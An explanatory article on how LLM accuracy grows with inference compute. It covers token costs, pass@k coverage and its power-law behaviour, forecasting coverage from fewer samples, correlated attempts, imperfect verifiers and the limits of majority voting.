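# How accuracy in large language models grows with the tokens spent on reasoning, and what the trade-off implies

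## Tokens, inference compute and the accuracy curve

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers can raise accuracy by training a model for longer, building a larger one, or letting an existing model generate more text before it gives its final answer, for instance by working through the problem step by step or trying it many times. Researchers call this last method inference scaling, or test-time scaling, because the extra computation goes into inference (running a finished model). Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, inference costs money on every question. The gain in accuracy depends heavily on how the model uses the extra text and on whether anything can check the result.

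### What a token is and what it costs

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, though it can be a single character or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. Different models also divide the same text differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable.

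A language model generates text one token at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) calls this procedure the standard recipe for modern language models. Software then picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. If the pick is partly random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

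The cost of each step depends mainly on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Call this number N. In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. From this count Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a cost of about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, so that

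cost of an answer ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 billion FLOPs per token, or 140 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With the same computation, a model with 8 billion parameters could write 8,750 tokens. This raises the question of whether a small model can match a large one by writing more tokens.

The formula needs some adjustment in practice. Generating each token also takes computation over the preceding text, for which Kaplan and colleagues add a term that grows with the text's length. By their formulas, this term equals 2N when the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent one token. For a width of 8,000 that happens at 96,000 tokens, so the term can be ignored for short answers but not for very long ones. Sparse models, which use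 only some of their parameters for any given token, need less compute than their total size suggests. One with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time, uses about as much compute per token as a dense model with 32 billion.

Processing the prompt also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a separate stage, called prefill, in which the model processes all the input tokens before it writes anything. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts the prompt once and the generated tokens once per attempt when it totals the compute for trying a problem many times. The input hardly matters for a one-line math question, but it can be a large part of the total for a programming task that involves reading long files. A figure for "tokens used" therefore means little without a note on whether it includes input.

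The number of FLOPs also doesn't determine how long a user waits. In the simplest case in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the time per token is either the time a chip needs to read the model's parameters from memory or the time it needs for the arithmetic, whichever is longer. The chip reads the parameters once for all the requests it is handling at that moment, so up to a point it can generate several answers in parallel with no added delay. The tokens of a single answer can't be generated in parallel, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens and one answer of 10,000 tokens use a similar number of FLOPs, but the long one may take about ten times as long to arrive.

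### An arithmetic problem and four terms

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The cafeteria now has 9 apples, but in the paper's example, a model that has to answer immediately replies 27.

Suppose someone asks a model this question ten times and gets 27 on six tries, 9 (the correct answer) on three and 49 on one. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one try is correct, which here is about 30%. For a whole benchmark, pass@1 is the average of that chance over all the problems.

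Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The apple problem counts as covered at k = 10 because 9 was among the ten answers. Coverage never falls as k grows, and it is often far above single-attempt accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each, and 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts.

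However, coverage counts a correct answer even if nobody can tell which answer is correct. A person who didn't know the solution to the apple problem might well choose 27 from the ten replies. Identifying the correct answer requires a verifier, which can be any means of judging a candidate answer. A crude verifier for this problem could check that the cafeteria doesn't end up with more than 29 apples, which rules out 49 but not 27. Working out 23 − 20 + 6 on a calculator rules out both.

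Verifiers for real tasks differ in strength similarly. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, and a test suite can run a program and compare its output with the expected result. Math word problems have no such tool, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They generated 100 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest estimate. In the verifier's training data, they labeled solutions correct whenever the final number was right, including some with faulty reasoning, so its estimates were only a proxy for sound work.

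The fourth term, chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. For the apple problem, it might be "23 minus 20 is 3, and 3 plus 6 is 9." Once the model has written the first 3, only one addition remains. A model uses roughly the same amount of computation on every token, so an immediate answer gets very little, and writing out the steps lets the model use more on a harder problem.

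Cobbe and colleagues found that when they trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give final answers with no steps, its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Wei and colleagues then showed that a large model needed no extra training to benefit from writing out steps. Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the same benchmark, GSM8K. Much smaller models gained nothing or got worse. One with 8 billion parameters dropped from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the researchers describe the reasoning of small models as fluent but illogical.

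Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help without the reasoning by prompting LaMDA, another Google model, to print a row of dots where the reasoning would go. The model scored 6.4%, compared with 6.5% with no extra tokens and 14.3% with a real chain of thought. Placing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). These results suggest that a token count primarily measures the compute used, and that tokens improve accuracy when they contain something the answer can build on. They come from one 2022 model that had no training in how to use the dots, so they don't prove that filler is always useless.

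### Proposing, checking and three ways to spend tokens

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes all methods of inference scaling in terms of two roles, a proposer that generates candidate answers and a verifier that chooses among them. Extra computation can improve the proposals, for example by having the model revise its earlier attempt, or it can go into choosing among them.

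Chen and colleagues' work on code shows how much accuracy can depend on how answers are checked. A version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of the problems on a single attempt. When they drew 100 attempts per problem and picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure rose to 44.5%. Picking an attempt that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The model's attempts were equally good in both cases, so the whole difference came from how one was selected. Because the tests also defined success, 77.5% is a ceiling that a user with no tests couldn't expect to reach.

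There are three basic ways to spend the tokens:

- Many separate attempts. The model answers the apple question ten times from scratch, and something (a vote, a calculator, a trained verifier) selects one of the answers.
- Successive revisions. The model answers 27, receives its answer back with a request to check it or with a report of what went wrong, and tries again.
- One longer chain of thought. The model works out 9 and then, before answering, tests it by going backward: 9 minus 6 is 3, and 3 plus 20 is 23.

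When a model makes separate attempts, a mistake in one can't affect the others, but there is still the problem of choosing among the answers. In a revision or a long chain, the early text stays in the model's context, which helps if it was nearly right and can hurt if it took the wrong approach. For this reason, Snell and colleagues expected revisions to suit easier problems, and separate attempts to suit problems where the model may need a different approach.

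The boundaries between these methods aren't sharp. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts revisions and long chains into one category, because both work on a single unfinished text. It also adds a category for search over partial answers, in which a program scores half-finished solutions, drops the weak ones and lets the model continue the rest. Many practical systems combine several of these methods.

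### Reading the accuracy curve

Researchers evaluate these methods by plotting average accuracy against the budget, which they may measure in tokens, FLOPs, attempts or dollars. Hariri and colleagues stress that such a curve describes a whole system, not just the model. The prompt, verifier and stopping rule all affect it, so one model can have many curves. The curve may not rise, even when the method is called "scaling".

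The budget usually runs along a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens takes up as much room as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Curves for inference scaling often look fairly straight on such an axis, and a straight line there means that each equal gain in accuracy needs the same multiple of tokens. Here is an invented example in which every tenfold increase adds ten percentage points:

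| Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Extra tokens for the last ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | – |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

The formula for this line is accuracy = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(tokens / 1,000). Doubling the tokens adds about three points anywhere on the line, whether that means another thousand tokens or another half a million. On a linear axis, the same numbers would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

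The line must eventually bend, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that curves for repeated attempts look nearly straight between about 20% and 80% accuracy but are S-shaped over a wider range. When a chart shows two systems, the horizontal distance between their curves gives the ratio of the compute they need to reach the same score. If one curve sits a tenfold step to the left of the other, that system needs a tenth of the compute.

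A chart of this kind brought inference scaling to wide attention on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plotted o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians. Its two panels showed accuracy rising with training compute and with test-time compute, both on logarithmic axes. *OpenAI o1 results*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC puzzle benchmark, described this pattern as accuracy rising linearly while compute rose exponentially. The compute axes had no numbers, so readers could not tell how much compute a given accuracy required. ARC Prize's own test gave a rough indication of how much more compute o1 used, since it took 70 hours on the 400 public puzzles and OpenAI's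 earlier GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

The AIME scores also show that different ways of spending tokens work well together. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1, using a long chain of thought, solved 74% on a single attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI reported that the best models were by then scoring too high on GSM8K for it to be useful in comparing them, and the same has since become true of AIME.

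In 2022 users got a chain of thought by writing worked examples into the prompt. After o1, developers trained models to produce one, and then let users adjust how much reasoning the models did. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, let users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models let them turn thinking on or off and control its budget. By 2026 effort settings are a normal feature of leading models. A setting such as "high" doesn't specify a number of tokens, so two developers' "high" settings may use quite different amounts of computation. Users often can't see how much reasoning a model has done. OpenAI's models, for example, leave the reasoning tokens out of the answer, although OpenAI bills them as output.

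## Sampling many independent answers

The simplest way to spend more tokens is to have a model attempt the same problem many times from scratch.

### Coverage on one problem

Let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage after k attempts is therefore

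coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so coverage is 65%. Coverage reaches 90% at 22 attempts. Each further attempt removes a tenth of the remaining chance of failure, so the failure rate falls exponentially. When p is small, reaching 90% takes about 2.3/p attempts, or about 2,300 when p = 0.001.

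Researchers don't know p, so they estimate coverage from a finite number of attempts. The usual method, from the Codex work of Chen and colleagues, is to generate N attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k of the N attempts would contain at least one correct one. This works only for k up to N. In the apple example, three of the ten replies were correct. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and 21 of those contain no correct reply, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Putting p = 0.3 straight into the formula gives 51%, and this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

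### Easy and hard problems together

A benchmark behaves differently from a single problem because p varies between problems. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a benchmark where every problem has p = 0.05, which gives about the same single-attempt accuracy.

| Attempts per problem | Problems with p = 0.1 | Problems with p = 0.001 | Mixed benchmark | Uniform benchmark |
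|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

On the mixed benchmark, the three tenfold increases in attempts add about 28, 22 and 27 percentage points, so coverage looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. The early gains come from the easier half, which is almost fully solved by 100 attempts, and the later gains come from the harder half. The uniform benchmark is also almost fully solved by 100 attempts. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result that, for a given single-attempt accuracy, any variation in p lowers coverage at every k above 1.

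In the mixed case, each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. The first attempt at a randomly drawn problem has a 5% chance of success. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls to 2.7% after ten failures and 0.15% after fifty.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare two policies for spending a limited budget on a large pool of problems whose answers can be checked automatically. One keeps trying a problem until the model solves it. The other makes one attempt and, if it fails, moves the problem to the back of the queue. On a very large pool with the mixture above, the first policy needs 505 attempts per solved problem on average (10 for an easy one and 1,000 for a hard one). The second initially solves one problem for every 20 attempts, although its advantage shrinks as the easy problems run out. Meir and colleagues prove that when attempts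 are independent, a single attempt per round is the best policy, whatever the mix of difficulties.

### The 2024 experiments

Brown and colleagues measured coverage over a much wider range of attempts than most earlier work. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four sets of problems: GSM8K, the harder math benchmark MATH, competitive programming problems from CodeContests, and math problems to be proved in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. For a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs to fix in software projects, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts, each a whole session of reading and editing files.

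Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. The smaller Llama model covered 82.9% of the MATH problems at 100 attempts and 98.4% at 10,000. Some much weaker models improved by larger factors. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

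Some of the Pythia gain is probably luck. MATH grades only the final answer, and in 10,000 tries even a very poor model can guess many answers that are small whole numbers. To check for this on GSM8K, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led the smaller Llama model to a correct answer, and judged over 90% of them sound. That is good evidence for the Llama results on GSM8K, but not for the Pythia results on MATH, where the model is fifty times smaller and the problems are harder. Guessing is a more serious problem on multiple-choice tests. With four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves such tests out of its coverage curves.

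The researchers found that they could fit many of the curves with an exponentiated power law. With a and b as positive constants for a particular model and benchmark, it is

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)).

On a logarithmic axis, this gives the S-shape that Forethought describes. Models from the same family had similarly shaped curves on a given task, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed roughly a constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. The law had exceptions, as it fitted the Lean results poorly and none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

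Faulty checkers also affected the results. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench issues, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, which lets some wrong solutions pass if the model tries often enough. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct. The only GSM8K problem on which the larger Llama model never matched the answer key had a wrong answer in the key.

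On the two benchmarks without an automatic checker, a user would have benefited far less than the coverage figures suggest. Coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting or a trained scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. This is partly because a rare correct answer doesn't change which answer is most common.

### Why the average follows a power law

On any one problem, the failure rate should fall exponentially, but under the fitted law the average over a benchmark falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that, for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, while the average over problems followed a power law.

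The problems with very small p explain this. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem whose p is well above 1/k and has probably failed on any whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is a power law.

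Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates, which describes how the benchmark's problems are spread over the possible values of p. Suppose that, close to p = 0,

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1), with C and b positive.

Then for large k,

−log(coverage) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the unsolved share. In words, if the number of very hard problems follows a power law near zero, the unsolved share falls as a power law in the number of attempts, and the first exponent determines the second. The researchers also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in coverage implies this pattern among the hardest problems.

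The proof replaces (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is accurate for small p, and averages it over the density. Substituting z = kp moves the factor k^(−b) outside the integral, and the remaining integral is the gamma function. For example, if a benchmark's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, single-attempt accuracy would be the same, but only 0.2% of problems would remain unsolved after 9 attempts.

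The exponent b determines how many more attempts further progress takes. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for b = 1, four times for b = 0.5 and sixteen times for b = 0.25. The smaller Llama model's results on MATH imply a b of about 0.5, since its unsolved share fell by a factor of 11 while the number of attempts grew a hundredfold, but the last point on that curve is based on only two unsolved problems out of 128. Meir and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which b was usually below 1. When b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a random problem is infinite in theory, because the hardest problems dominate the average.

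Some distributions of difficulty don't produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem with a second case, in which the density falls so quickly near zero that the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. The two-group benchmark doesn't follow a power law either, because none of its problems has p below 0.001. Its coverage curve looks straight up to 1,000 attempts, then reaches 99.998% at 10,000. A line that looks straight over a thousandfold range is therefore weak evidence for a power law. No finite benchmark can follow one forever, because eventually only its hardest solvable problems remain and the unsolved share falls exponentially. If the model can't solve some problems at all, coverage levels off below 100%.

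### Forecasting coverage from fewer attempts

Drawing 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict coverage at large k from a small sample. The obvious method is to plot −log(coverage) against k on logarithmic axes and extend the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead count the successes on each problem, fit a distribution to the values of p, and calculate coverage at any k from that. If a problem has no successes, its p could be anywhere from zero to roughly one over the number of attempts, so for these problems the fit uses only their share of the total. With all the Pythia data, the two methods gave similar exponents. On simulated data with a known exponent, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller.

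In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why the straight-line method does badly. It treats the points on the curve as separate measurements, although they all come from the same attempts. It also fits the part of the curve at small k, where the problems that matter at large k have hardly any effect. They found the newer method biased too, and replaced it with a beta-binomial model, which assumes that p follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and is fitted directly to the success counts. They also devote a larger share of the attempts to problems that the language model has rarely solved. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the earlier methods in every comparison they ran.

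All such forecasts depend on an assumption about problems too hard for the model to solve in the sampled attempts. If the harder group's p in the two-group benchmark is lowered from 0.001 to 0.0001, coverage at ten attempts barely changes, from 33.1% to 32.6%, but coverage at 1,000 attempts drops from 82% to 55%.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem generally don't determine coverage beyond n attempts, even with an unlimited number of problems. This is because the success counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p. Singh and Singh construct two benchmarks that would produce identical success counts at 64 attempts per problem, although the unsolved share falls as a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other. More attempts per problem could reveal the difference,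 but adding more problems of the same kind never would.

They then applied this to the data from Brown and colleagues. For four combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the range of unsolved shares at 1,000 attempts consistent with 16 attempts per problem. The highest share was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, with the widest range for the larger Llama model on MATH. At 64 attempts, the range on MATH narrowed to about 3%. The beta-binomial forecast was much less reliable on GSM8K, where it understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85 under one reasonable way of treating the data. Nearly all of those failures came from a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts and which a smooth curve fitted to the other problems does little to predict. It seems reasonable to trust a forecast for a few times the measured number of attempts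 more than one for a hundred times as many, and to treat the longer forecast as conditional on the assumed distribution.

### Tests on reasoning models

None of the models in the 2024 experiments had the training in long chains of thought that became common after o1. Hariri and colleagues measured coverage for a range of open reasoning models on 120 questions from four math competitions of 2024 and 2025. The following table gives some of their results.

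| Model | One attempt | At least one of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.6% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 63.7% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 47.4% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.3% | 64.2% |

Repeated sampling still helps these models, but the remaining problems are hard to solve this way. For the Qwen model, 80 times as many attempts reduced the share of problems left unsolved only to about a third of its starting value. The comparison between effort settings is rough because some prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, left out an instruction on how to format the answer.

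Coverage grew even more slowly in a test on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original math problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems. Coverage was 29% for one run, 35% for two, 39% for four, 43% for eight, 45% for sixteen and 46% for all 32. The gain from each doubling shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5, and extending the trend suggested a limit below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

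These results can't rule out that GPT-5 had some chance of solving the remaining problems. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Errors in the benchmark may also have caused some of the failures, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced corrections to 42% of the problems in June 2026.

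Newer models have since gone well past this apparent limit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 87% on the corrected problems. On Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the same tier for that later model. The limit for GPT-5 applied only to what more samples from that model could achieve, and a model that scores 98% has little left to gain from sampling on the same problems.

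Higher coverage is most directly useful in formal proof, because the checker identifies a correct attempt. The model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which writes each Lean proof from scratch, solved 48 problems on one benchmark with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64, and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 problems and the next five added an average of about 7 each, so the gains were still substantial at 2,048 attempts.

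Reinforcement learning, the method that produces most reasoning models, can change how coverage grows with the number of attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two models before and after such training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially in math, single-attempt accuracy rose while coverage at 1,024 attempts fell. This can happen if training raises p on many problems but pushes it close to zero on a few, because coverage over many attempts depends almost entirely on those few. Coverage sometimes rose too. On BoxNet, a planning task that was very hard for the original models, training on math raised one model's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%.

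Part of the reason may be that the trained model uses fewer strategies. Cheng and colleagues sorted 16 answers per question from each model by strategy and found an average of 3.24 strategies before training and 2.66 after. On one programming question, the original model's answers used three strategies, while the trained model's answers all used the same one. But training didn't simply remove options, since about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16.

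### When the attempts aren't independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds if every attempt at a problem, under fixed settings, has the same chance of success regardless of how the others turned out. Ordinary repeated sampling comes close to this. Bay and Yearick examined five batches of 256 attempts by a small Llama model on each of 500 MATH problems. Apart from random noise, a problem's success rate hardly changed from batch to batch, and the correlation between attempts on the same problem was about 0.0007.

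Independent attempts can still be very similar. If a model starts nearly every proof the same way, a theorem that needs a different start has a very small p, and the formula correctly predicts slow progress. *EconProver* (2025) looked at the first 20 tokens of many proof attempts and found that accuracy closely tracked the number of different openings. Going from 8 to 32 attempts raised accuracy by 6.1 points, and going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6. At the extreme, software that always picks the most probable token should produce the same answer every time, so p is either 0 or 1 and more attempts don't help.

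Attempts are not independent when they share something that varies from one batch to the next. For example, a program might have the model write one plan and then make ten attempts that all follow it. If half of all plans never lead to a correct answer and the other half give each attempt a 20% chance, a single attempt still succeeds 10% of the time on average. But coverage at ten attempts is 45%, instead of the 65% that independent attempts would give, and more attempts on the same plan can't raise it above 50%. Drawing a new plan for each attempt would make the original formula apply again.

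*UpSkill* (2026) suggests a rough correction for correlated attempts, which counts k of them as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts. In the example with the plans, ρ is 1/9, so ten attempts count as five, which gives a coverage of 41%, fairly close to the true 45%. But for 100 attempts the correction gives 58%, above the limit of 50%. Bay and Yearick explain that the formula gives the exact number of independent attempts that would measure average accuracy equally precisely, while coverage depends on the whole distribution of p.

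Attempts also stop being independent if the model can learn from earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its previous answer or repairs code after seeing an error message. With these methods, p can rise or fall from one attempt to the next, so a coverage curve measured on fresh attempts can't predict the result.

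## Choosing the right answer among the samples

High coverage helps a user only if something picks a correct answer from the samples, and that choice can go wrong even when many of them are right. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the accuracy of the returned answer as coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing a correct answer when the samples contain one. If that chance is 88%, accuracy can't go above 88%, however many samples the model draws. In practice the chance usually isn't fixed, and it can fall as the pool grows because each extra sample may add a wrong answer that looks right.

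### The pool and the returned answer

Hariri and colleagues measured this gap in their August 2026 study of reasoning models. They collected about 1.95 million responses from open models and released 1,403,520 of them. The released responses cover the 120 competition questions described earlier, 186 problems from other 2025 and 2026 math competitions, and 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. Each model answered every question 80 times. The researchers applied all the selectors to the same stored responses, so none could benefit from a luckier set of samples.

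They describe the pool by the share of questions on which at least t of k responses are correct, for every t from 1 to k. At t = 1 this is coverage, and at t = k it is the share of questions that the model gets right in all k responses. They describe the returned answer by the accuracy of the whole system, including the selector, and they include the selector's computation in the total computation. The table shows both measures for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the 120 questions.

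| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One response correct | 75.6% |
| At least one of 80 correct | 91.7% |
| All 80 correct | 43.3% |
| Majority vote of 80 | 78.3% |
| Response with the highest total log-probability | 77.5% |
| Response with the highest average log-probability per token | 65.8% |

Sampling 80 times raised coverage by 16 points, but voting among the samples raised accuracy by less than 3. The last two rows use the probability the model assigned to its own text as a measure of confidence. Choosing a response by the per-token average of this measure did worse than taking one at random.

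### Exact checks and imperfect ones

With a proof checker such as Lean's, any accepted proof is valid, so accuracy equals coverage. If the checker sometimes rejects a valid proof, for example because it runs out of time, the only consequence is that more samples are needed. The checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can change what a theorem means.

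Most other verifiers accept some wrong answers. Let p be the share of samples that are correct, t the share of correct samples that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose 10% of samples are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts only 1% of wrong answers, 9 wrong ones get through, and 91% of the accepted answers are correct. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, but doesn't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

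The same result is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. This likelihood ratio is 9 for the weaker verifier above and 90 for the better one. On a problem where only one sample in 1,000 is correct, the answers the better verifier accepts are right 8% of the time, and raising that to 90% would take a ratio of about 9,000. So the problems that need the most samples also need the most reliable verifier. This assumes the user takes the first accepted answer. A vote among the accepted answers can do better if the wrong ones differ from each other.

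Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this limit for code. They had models generate programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let those models match it.

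They also penalized wrong programs. Problems that take the model many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong, so at some point another attempt does more harm than good on average. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computation, and sometimes zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one.

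### Where voting converges

Majority voting works without a verifier as long as software can compare the answers. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer on a single attempt. The vote therefore settles on the model's most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong.

How fast this happens depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. If the model can give m different answers, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote of K samples returns the most likely one with probability at least

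1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2).

Halving the margin γ quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that some problems do need a number of samples proportional to 1/γ², so a better proof couldn't lower this requirement in general.

If the ten replies to the apple problem reflect the model's true probabilities, the model gives the wrong answer, 27, 60% of the time and the correct answer, 9, 30% of the time. A single attempt is then right 30% of the time, but a vote among 25 samples is right only about 5% of the time, and a vote among 100 almost never. A correct answer doesn't always need half the votes, though, and can win with 20% if the wrong answers are scattered. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that a record of which samples were right or wrong is therefore enough to calculate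 coverage but generally not the accuracy of voting, which also depends on which wrong answers match.

Wrong answers often match each other. On 650 of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, gpt-oss at high effort gave no correct response in 80 attempts. Most of these questions have around ten options, so random guessing would almost never miss 80 times in a row. The model must have strongly favored particular wrong options, so voting over more samples would not correct these answers.

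As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct, though it may rise above that level first. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and a single attempt is right 80% of the time on half of the problems and 45% of the time on the rest. Voting accuracy then rises from 62.5% with one sample to about 68% with nine, before falling toward 50% as more samples are added.

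| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 11 | 99% | 37% | 68% |
| 101 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |

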